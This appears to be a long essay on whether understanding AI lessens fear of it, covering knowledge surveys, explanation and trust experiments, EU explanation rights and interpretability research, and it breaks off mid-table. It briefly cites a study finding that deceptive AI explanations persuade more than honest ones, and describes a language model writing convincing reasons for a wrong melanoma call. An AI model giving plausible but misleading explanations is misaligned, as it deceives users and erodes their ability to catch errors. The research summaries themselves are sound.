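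Many researchers probably see a 10% chance of disaster from AI and are still excited about it. People who work with a danger every day may stop fearing it while still seeing it clearly. So the experts' enthusiasm doesn't show that they think AI is safe.

### What there is to know

Whether knowledge about AI reassures people depends on what they learn. A person who learns that a chatbot writes its replies by predicting one token after another may stop worrying that it secretly resents them. If they then learn that the chatbot's makers can't fully explain its behaviour, they may be as alarmed as the outsiders Amodei describes.

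Tully and colleagues compare AI to a magic trick, which is less wonderful once the audience knows how it works. The comparison only partly fits large neural networks, because even their developers can't fully explain them.

This makes a single literacy score hard to interpret. In some of their studies, Tully and colleagues used a 25-question test covering where companies use AI, technical concepts, good practice and regulation. They found the same pattern for receptivity when they checked questions on technical understanding, limitations and ethics separately, but people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. The link with fear comes from the total score on the 17-question test. Knowing what AI can't do might go with less fear while knowing that its makers can't explain it goes with more, and the total would show only the net effect.

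### The deficit model

People have blamed opposition to new technologies on ignorance since long before chatbots. Researchers call this explanation the deficit model. It holds that the public resists technologies such as nuclear power or genetic engineering because it doesn't understand the science, and would accept them if it did.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested whether people who know more about science view it more favourably, using 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included true-or-false questions, such as whether only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. For each survey, the researchers estimated the link between knowledge and favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education. They then pooled 499 such estimates.

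The average correlation was 0.08, so a person whose knowledge is one standard deviation above average (about the 84th percentile) would have an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than average (about the 53rd percentile). General scientific knowledge was more strongly linked to attitudes to science as a whole (0.14), but had practically no link to attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted those attitudes better, so knowing about the technology in question seems to matter more than knowing about science in general. The researchers also cite a British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology included both its strongest supporters and strongest opponents.

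Later work suggests that the weak positive link is almost universal. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 149,014 people in 144 countries and found that people with more scientific knowledge viewed science more favourably in every country except Morocco. The standardised link was 0.16, close to the 2008 figure for science as a whole. The researchers admit that their three-item knowledge measure was crude; one item asked only whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

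The deficit model therefore has some truth to it, but its critics reject the conclusion that education will remove opposition. Sturgis and colleagues note that experiments that gave people information have produced mixed results at best. They also describe a political objection, which is that officials who assume their opponents are ignorant can dismiss justified criticism. This matters for AI, where many of the people raising the alarm are AI researchers. Sturgis and colleagues also mention a study of biofuels in which people who knew more about the science saw more risk, so the link can run the other way for a particular technology.

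### Teaching people about AI

All the figures so far compare people who already differ in how much they know about AI, so they don't show whether learning more reduces fear. People who find AI frightening may score low because they avoid reading about it. Sturgis and colleagues raise a similar possibility for science in general, that people who already like it may go on to learn more.

Another factor, such as gender, could affect both knowledge and fear. In one of the Tully studies men scored higher on the literacy test than women, and in Pew's surveys men are less wary of AI. The fear figure from the fifth study is a simple slope that doesn't adjust for gender. In comparisons that rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge, a confident person may also claim to know a lot and not to be afraid, without knowing much.

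More people are using AI, with no obvious effect on how much they worry about it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that Pew found 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024. Pew's measure of public concern hardly changed over roughly the same period. But using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works, and concern might have risen more if fewer people had used them.

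A better test would be to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and compare the change in their fear with the change in a similar group who had no lessons. Several recent projects have at least questioned the same people before and after a class. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) comes closest to supporting the popular belief that understanding AI reduces fear of it. Before the course, students talked about the unknown and about AI taking their jobs. Afterwards, one said that "understanding it has made me fear it less". Others were more confident that they could find a niche in their field that AI would affect less. Their relief came from a better view of their own prospects rather than from knowing how a network computes anything.

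The result also depends on what researchers mean by anxiety. The questionnaire in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) includes items about feeling anxious when learning to use AI and about AI making people dependent or lazy. Students averaged 3.09 on the learning items but 4.46 on the fear that AI would make people "even lazier". Almost any decent class should reduce anxiety about learning to use AI, but it might not reduce the fear that AI makes people lazy. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) measured only how confident students felt before and after the course, and warns that without a control group its results are not evidence of cause and effect.

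Trust in AI and general attitudes toward it can move in opposite directions. After the workshops described in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), the 12 participants trusted chatbots' advice less (down from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5) but had a more favourable attitude to AI overall (up from 3.23 to 3.59). With so few participants, these changes could easily be due to chance. If they were real, they would be sensible, since a person can like a tool without believing everything it produces.

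A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite of the effect the deficit model predicts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. Soares, who argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction, gave a talk and then had a longer conversation with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

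These people had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the speaker helped run the survey, and there was no control group. The survey also measured perceived risk, not fear. Still, the newcomers left knowing more about one side of AI and thinking AI was more dangerous. Their confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group.

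## Do explanations make people more at ease with a machine's decisions?

A short explanation can make people feel that they understand how a machine decides, and make them more willing to rely on it. It can also make them more likely to follow the machine when it is wrong. Few experiments on explanations measure fear. Most measure trust, willingness to use a system, or whether people take its advice, which are only indirect signs of how comfortable people are with a decision.

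### A stricter standard for machines

People demand more explanation from a machine than from a person who does the same job. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) point out in *The Human Black-Box* that judges, recruiters and doctors often don't say how they reach their decisions, and this causes much less concern. Their paper opens with Eric Loomis, who objected that he couldn't find out how COMPAS had scored his risk of reoffending. A judge's own estimate might have been just as hard to inspect.

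Three experiments in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* measured this double standard, with about 200 people in each. Participants read about a prison sentence, a job application or a medical scan. Half read that a human had assessed the case, and half that an algorithm had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with demands for an explanation, for example that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it had considered. The average rating was higher for the algorithm in all three experiments: 5.79 compared with 5.17 for the judge, 5.66 compared with 4.73 for the recruiter, and 5.77 compared with 5.43 for the radiologist.

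People want explanations from humans too, but less than they want them from machines. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because people believe they already know how humans decide.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. When they later rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

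One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works. They probably want to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio works. Once they have connected it, they may feel they know how the speaker works.

Bonezzi and colleagues applied the same idea to decisions. In each of three experiments, they assigned about 400 people at random to four groups, which considered either a human or an algorithm. Some participants rated their understanding of the decision-maker straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"):

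| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a prisoner for parole | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter watching video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants first rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm, but the gap shrank to 0.19 points after they had to write down what they knew. The parole algorithm was COMPAS, whose weights are secret, so even the lower rating of 3.96 probably overstated how well participants understood it.

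In hiring, 0.80 points of the original 1.77-point gap remained. Some of this understanding may have been real, since many people have been to job interviews and some have conducted them.

### Why humans seem easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people work out how a judge decides by imagining how they themselves would decide. Psychologists call this projection. People do it more with those who seem similar to them, so they should do it less with an algorithm.

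To test this, the researchers changed how well people thought they could do the judge's job. They told half of 400 participants that assessing whether a prisoner will reoffend is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told the other half that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants in the "easy" group rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 in the "difficult" group. For an algorithm, the ratings were practically the same (3.96 and 3.99). The claims about ordinary people changed how well participants thought they understood judges, even though participants had learned nothing about how judges work.

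Participants' ratings of how well they thought they understood their own way of assessing a prisoner had a correlation of 0.76 with their ratings for the judge and 0.48 with their ratings for the algorithm. This means the ratings shared 58% of their variation in the judge's case and 23% in the algorithm's. So participants may have projected onto the algorithm too, though the 23% could also come from people who give high ratings to everything.

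In another experiment, participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist before rating their understanding. The task lowered the radiologist's average rating from 4.17 to 3.25, about the same as the 3.23 an algorithm received without the task. For the algorithm, the same task did not significantly change its rating.

Bonezzi and colleagues also tested whether this sense of understanding affects trust. They asked 300 people to imagine that they had applied for a job and failed a video screening. Participants trusted the decision more if a recruiter had made it (4.05 out of 7) than if an algorithm had (2.88). They also rated their understanding of the algorithm 1.52 points lower, and each point of understanding went with 0.29 points more trust. The part of the trust gap that runs through understanding is therefore:

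1.52 × 0.29 ≈ 0.44 points

The total trust gap was about 1.18 points, so understanding accounts for about 37% of it and leaves 0.74 points unexplained. The estimate assumes that understanding leads to trust, but people who dislike algorithms might also be quicker to say they don't understand them. Even if the assumption is right, people who felt they understood the algorithm as well as they understood the recruiter would still trust the algorithm less.

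The paper ends with the question of whether people hold algorithms to unreasonably high standards, since algorithms are often more accurate than the humans they replace. The experiments don't settle this, because they show why people might ask too little of judges, not whether they ask too much of machines. A stricter standard for machines can also be sensible, because one hiring algorithm can repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it. An applicant can also ask a recruiter for reasons, though the recruiter may not know their own reasons.

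### What a short explanation can do

If people distrust algorithms partly because they feel they don't understand them, a good explanation should help. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this in medicine in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. In five experiments with 2,699 people, they found the same illusion about doctors that Bonezzi and colleagues found about judges: people believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's. This made them more reluctant to use the algorithm.

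In two of the experiments, some participants saw a simple picture of how a doctor or an algorithm checks a mole for skin cancer. One version showed the algorithm comparing a photo of the mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, then rating the risk as low or high. In one experiment, the picture raised how well people felt they understood the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 out of 7, and their willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31. Willingness to use a doctor was 5.32 with a similar picture, so the gap between doctor and algorithm nearly disappeared. In the other, willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.66 to 5.49, but about half of the gap remained.

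The researchers then tested this on the public with Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. One advertisement said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times, and people clicked on 6.36% of those with the explanation, nearly double the 3.29% for those without it.

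However, clicking on an advertisement doesn't show that someone would trust an app with a diagnosis. People may also have clicked because the second advertisement sounded more specific, not because they understood the algorithm better. The picture in the earlier experiments has a different weakness. A neural network trained on photos of moles doesn't usually search a library of them when it receives a new one, because training has already turned the old photos into weights. The picture gives a fair idea of what such a system achieves, but little idea of how it measures similarity, which anyone asked to explain the system would probably have to leave out.

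So people's sense of understanding can rise by a point and a half without their learning much. That could reassure the public even if researchers never open the black box, but the reassurance may not be justified.

People may be willing to use a system without being at ease with it. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* describes an experiment in which 750 people had only middling trust in a symptom checker app's explanations, yet 91.5% said they would consider using such an app.

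### Would people rather have an explanation or the right answer?

People say that explanations matter to them, especially when a decision has serious consequences. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 people rated how important it was for 20 uses of AI to be explainable in non-technical terms, even if the AI was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a human.

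The pattern was almost identical in samples chosen to match the American and British populations. Participants rated the importance of interpretability at 3.70 on average in the United States and 3.68 in Britain, and in both countries they rated it about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources separately, for example by describing vaccines as plentiful or in short supply. High stakes raised the importance rating by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

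But people gave up some of this interpretability when it made the AI less accurate. The researchers asked 112 participants to set a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable AI and a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average, participants moved it towards accuracy, and they moved it further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had said interpretability mattered most.

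This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers repeated the study with 1,344 people who matched the US population, and their figures show roughly how far the average response was from the neutral point, in standard deviations:

*t* ÷ √(number of ratings) = 19.00 ÷ √6,720 ≈ 0.23

That is a modest preference for accuracy. In this larger study, high stakes shifted the slider by another 0.06 standard deviations and scarcity by 0.03, effects the researchers call extremely small. They acknowledge that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive. Participants also had to make a trade-off on the slider that, according to Rudin, is often unnecessary.

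It makes sense to want both accuracy and explanations, and to put accuracy first. A patient would want to know why an AI system diagnosed cancer, but would care more that the diagnosis was right. Explanations are valuable partly because they help people judge whether a decision is correct and fair. If people have other good evidence of this, such as a long record of correct diagnoses, they may need an explanation less.

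Accepting opacity in exchange for accuracy is also risky, because officials can use opacity as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues recall a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### Explanations that fail to reassure

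Uber once installed a screen in its self-driving test cars to calm anxious passengers. It showed the road as the car's sensors registered it, with hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a ride that Upol Ehsan, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took in one of these cars. The screen made the ride feel stranger to Ehsan and didn't reassure him.

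On average, people seem to trust a machine more when its decisions are explained. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the main factor.

Several studies found that explanations had no benefit or even did harm. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding explanations reduced people's trust in a very accurate classifier and didn't change their trust in a very poor one. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* comes closer to measuring comfort, because it asked health professionals whether they felt reassured. Adding an explanation to the system's recommendation didn't significantly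 change their reassurance, trust or understanding. But the reported correlations imply that the study had only about two dozen participants, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations of a system's behaviour with contrastive ones, which say only why it did one thing rather than another. Full explanations led to less trust than no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complicated. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. In the bank example, "one fewer missed payment and you would have had the loan" is a contrastive explanation, and a page of weights is closer to a full one.

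Explanations can also raise new doubts. The symptom checker study suggests that this happens when an explanation conflicts with what someone already believes about an illness or how the app works. For example, a patient who learns that an app ignored their age may trust it less than one who never thought about it, which would hurt the company but not necessarily the patient.

After the Uber ride, Ehsan concluded that machines should give reasons the way people do. Ehsan and a colleague, Mark Riedl, took a neural network that played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They recorded people talking while playing the game, and trained a second network to turn the first network's moves into similar comments. One of its comments was that the frog was moving left to stay behind the blue truck.

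This post-hoc explanation is much easier to follow than a screen full of coloured shapes. But its words come from what human players said about their own moves, so it would sound right even if the network that was playing had moved left for a completely different reason.

### Empty reasons

People may accept a reason that contains no information. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues studied how people respond to requests for small favours. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people noticed when a request came without any reason, but an empty reason could satisfy them. They considered the content carefully only if something prompted them to, such as a larger inconvenience. Researchers call these empty reasons "placebic", after placebo pills, which contain no medicine. An example would be "The system recommends this meal because its algorithm selected it."

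In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people use a program that recommended food, with either no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust to real ones.

This result is striking, but the study was tiny. With ten people in each group, two groups would have to differ by nearly a full standard deviation to reach statistical significance, so real explanations could have been much better without the study showing it. A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Participants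 tended to rely on their own intuition, which is probably easier with pop songs than with nutrition.

Even people trained in AI can be reassured by meaningless explanations. MIT Technology Review reports that Microsoft researchers asked 11 of the company's AI professionals to examine a model with two popular interpretability tools, which chart what the model relies on. The tools sometimes helped them find missing data, but the professionals often misread the charts and trusted them too much, and some couldn't describe what the charts showed. The professionals became more willing to deploy the model, even when something seemed wrong to them and even when the researchers had manipulated the charts to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other machine-learning professionals found similar confusion and misplaced confidence.

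### When the machine is wrong

An explanation could justify people's trust in a machine by helping them notice its mistakes, so that they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If they follow it in both cases, they are over-relying on it, and the explanation has made them more comfortable without making them better at judging its decisions.

The largest recent experiment on this question involved skin cancer again. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system gave its opinion on every photo and was always right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw a map of the parts of the photo that had influenced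 the answer, or similar photos with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a map of the photo | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With reasons from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

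Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. If they had helped people tell good advice from bad, the losses in the last column would have been smaller with an explanation than without one.

The language model's reasons still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right in five cases out of six. The overall differences between the types of explanation could be due to chance, but the extra harm from the language model's reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant. The table also gives a rough idea of when the reasons would stop being useful. They added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, their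 net benefit over the answer alone is:

4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive as long as *p* is above about 0.58. So if the AI is usually right, persuasive reasons can improve people's decisions even if they don't help anyone notice a mistake. But people might become more sceptical of a system that made more mistakes. An average benefit also doesn't help a patient whose melanoma the AI has called harmless.

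The language model in this study received a diagnosis from a different neural network and wrote reasons to support it. In one case the network had mistaken a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". To someone without training, that sounds like the result of a careful examination. When the AI was right, people followed the language model's reasons more than the maps or similar photos, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

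The 153 primary care physicians in the second part of the study were much better at resisting the AI's errors. They had to name the skin condition in a photo, and wrong advice from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

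The physicians may have seemed resistant to bad advice partly because their task was so hard. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. To try to address this, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise offers partial protection. When physicians saw the AI's answer and the language model's reasons before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. The researchers therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

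Other recent experiments also find that explanations can leave accuracy unchanged. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence still rose. The study was small (its statistics imply about 27 participants), but its result is consistent with that of the much larger skin cancer experiment.

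Some discomfort seems useful. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied how people use an AI fact-checker that provides both explanations and the underlying evidence.

People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less on the evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are small and don't show whether the trust or the reliance came first. But an explanation that put this person at ease might also have stopped them from checking.

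The danger is greater if someone wants to mislead people. The title of one study gives its main finding: *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

### What European law requires

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but doesn't require anyone to open the black box. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in AI decisions (quoted in Nussberger and colleagues). When a decision is fully automated, the regulation also lets them give their own point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, according to *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025).

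The EU's newer AI law goes further for certain systems. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include some in employment, education, law enforcement and the courts. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

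The current value of this right is less clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment a few days earlier had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already, while the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk do not. The maker's duty to supply the information needed for an explanation is also postponed. Until December 2027, an employer might therefore have to give a rejected applicant an explanation even though the Act doesn't yet require its software supplier to help.

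Even when all the rules apply, an organisation could probably satisfy Article 86 without knowing what its model computed. The organisation has to describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a post-hoc explanation might be enough for both. A language model could write a very clear one, and the skin cancer experiment suggests that people without training would find it convincing whether or not the decision was right.

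The right to involve a human may reassure people more. Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that uses an algorithm to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought the decision-maker was more capable and better-intentioned when a human worked with the algorithm than when the process was fully automated. Whether the algorithm followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities had no clear effect on these ratings. The evidence is mixed, though, because two earlier studies found that adding a human made no significant difference to how fair people thought a process was.

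## Would a machine that thinks like a human be easier to interpret?

People feel that they understand a judge better than an algorithm partly because they imagine deciding the case themselves. Engineers might therefore make AI less opaque by building machines that think more like people. The argument has four steps:

1. People can usually follow one another's reasoning.
2. They can do this because they share concepts and get from one thought to the next in similar ways.
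3. A machine could have the same concepts and reason in the same ways.
4. People could then follow the machine's reasoning too.

This fits everyday experience, since people can follow a loan officer who thinks "three missed payments, so probably a fourth" but can't follow two million multiplications. However, the argument works for only some meanings of "thinks like a human".

### Three ways to be like a human

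A machine matches human behaviour if it gives the answers people would give. It shares human concepts if its activations represent the categories people use, such as "animal" or "debt". It shares human computation if it reaches its answers by the steps a person would take. The argument that a human-like machine would be easier to interpret requires shared concepts and, if people are to follow every step, shared computation. Behaviour is much easier to observe than concepts or computation, so people are tempted to infer the other two from it.

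Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, show why that is a mistake. They used 4.7 million answers from people who picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. To get comparable answers from VGG-16, a neural network that classifies images, they compared the activations that the three pictures produced near the end of the network. They paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's odd one out.

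The researchers then looked for the properties behind each set of choices. They gave every object a score for each property, such as how food-related or how round it was, and fitted the scores to predict the choices. This took 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Raters who didn't know whether a property came from people or the network judged that the human ones were mostly about what an object is. Many more of the network's were about what an object looks like, or a mixture of the two.

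In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Asked to pick the odd one out from broccoli, a lettuce and a hammer, a person might reject the hammer because it isn't food, and a network because it isn't green. Nobody could tell their reasons apart from that answer. But given broccoli, a green frog and a loaf of bread, the person would reject the frog and the network would reject the bread.

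Labels can also mislead. One of the network's properties looked like "animal", but cages and mesh also scored highly on it, and some pictures of animals scored very low. Common interpretability tools had suggested that the labels were roughly right. The discrepancies appeared only when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's properties directly with the human ones. Like VGG-16, which is an old network, the four others they tested relied more on appearance than people do.

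A machine can share our concepts without sharing our steps. To multiply 19 by 6, one person subtracts 6 from 120 and another adds 60 and 54, though both know what multiplication is. Neural networks seem to differ in a similar way. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, many kinds of network matched human judgements of shapes, but at different depths. The match was closest in the last layer of the convolutional networks (an older design for images) and in the middle layers of transformers trained on captioned pictures. *MAME* also found that people and networks agreed on the high-level features of images but differed in the early stages of processing.

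*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives the argument more support. It compared networks with very different designs, tasks and training data, and found that all of them had learned some of the same properties of images. These shared properties were also the ones that best matched activity in human brains, so networks may arrive at some human-like concepts without being designed to. However, reducing each network to fewer than ten of these properties had little effect on how brain-like it seemed. A network can therefore look very brain-like on this measure even when the shared properties are only a small part of what it represents.

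### Olah's curve

More capable AI might be easier to interpret if networks come to share human concepts as they improve. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, attributed a version of this idea to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation, but Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

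The post includes a graph of how interpretability changes as models become more powerful:

| Model | Its concepts | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a linear formula | Few and explicit | High |
| Middling | Confused | Low |
| Near human level | Crisp and human | Higher again |
| Well beyond human level | Crisp but alien | Falling |

Olah attributes the dip to middling models being too small to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled ones. For example, a small image network might have a unit that responds to both dogs and shaggy carpets because it has no room for a proper concept of a dog. A larger network could separate the two. Once models outperform people, the most useful concepts may be ones that no person has. Hubinger suspects that this final fall in interpretability depends on who is interpreting the model, and that people with help from other AI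 systems might still be able to do it.

If the curve is right, interpretability should be useful until AI reaches human level and for a little while after. But the post's only evidence for the rise in the middle is Olah's impression that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has clearer concepts than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate one. Olah had spent years looking inside such networks, so his impression deserves some weight, but it covers only two of them.

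*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the idea on nine image networks, ranging from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. More than 1,900 people took part. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine pictures that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should choose correctly, whereas guessing would be right half the time.

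People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks when given photographs as examples. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. The researchers also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions resembled human ones, because human-like decisions might come from human-like concepts. The more human-like networks were no easier to interpret.

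This is the most direct test of the question, and the result is discouraging, but it has two gaps. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't include AlexNet, so they didn't repeat the comparison that impressed Olah. They also tested units one at a time, and a network may spread a clear concept over many units that make no sense alone. A defender of the curve could add that the newest networks are already on the downward slope, but that would put the peak at an image classifier from 2014, and a curve whose peak can go anywhere fits almost any result.

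### Concepts that people don't have

Chess is a good place to look for alien concepts because machines play it far better than people do, and human players have a rich vocabulary for what they know. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the program's activations. AlphaZero presumably learned these concepts because they help any player, human or machine, to win.

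In another chess network, human concepts were harder to detect in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They used probes, simple formulas fitted to predict from a network's activations whether a concept applies. In the early layers, the probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

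Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's thinking becomes alien in its deeper layers, but there may be a simpler explanation. The last layers have to produce a move, and by then the network may have already used the information about the centre and no longer need it. A person who has decided to move a knight doesn't have to keep thinking about the reasons while picking it up. Either way, anyone who reads only the late layers will find few human concepts there, even though the network plays no better than the best humans.

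Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lack. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers assumed that a concept behind such a preference would be a list of weights *v*, one for each activation in a layer, that satisfies this condition throughout the continuation:

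*v* · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activations in a rejected line)

The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in the bank's formula, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Many lists would satisfy the condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total weight, which leaves most of the weights at zero. Sometimes AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, and in those cases they reversed the inequality.

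Most of these candidates were not worth teaching to anyone. The researchers tested each one by showing example positions to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play them well, and checking whether it improved on new examples. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. That left:

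0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed. People might still be able to learn the others, since some were already familiar or applied to only a single position, and the test used a network as the student rather than a person.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move:

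| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
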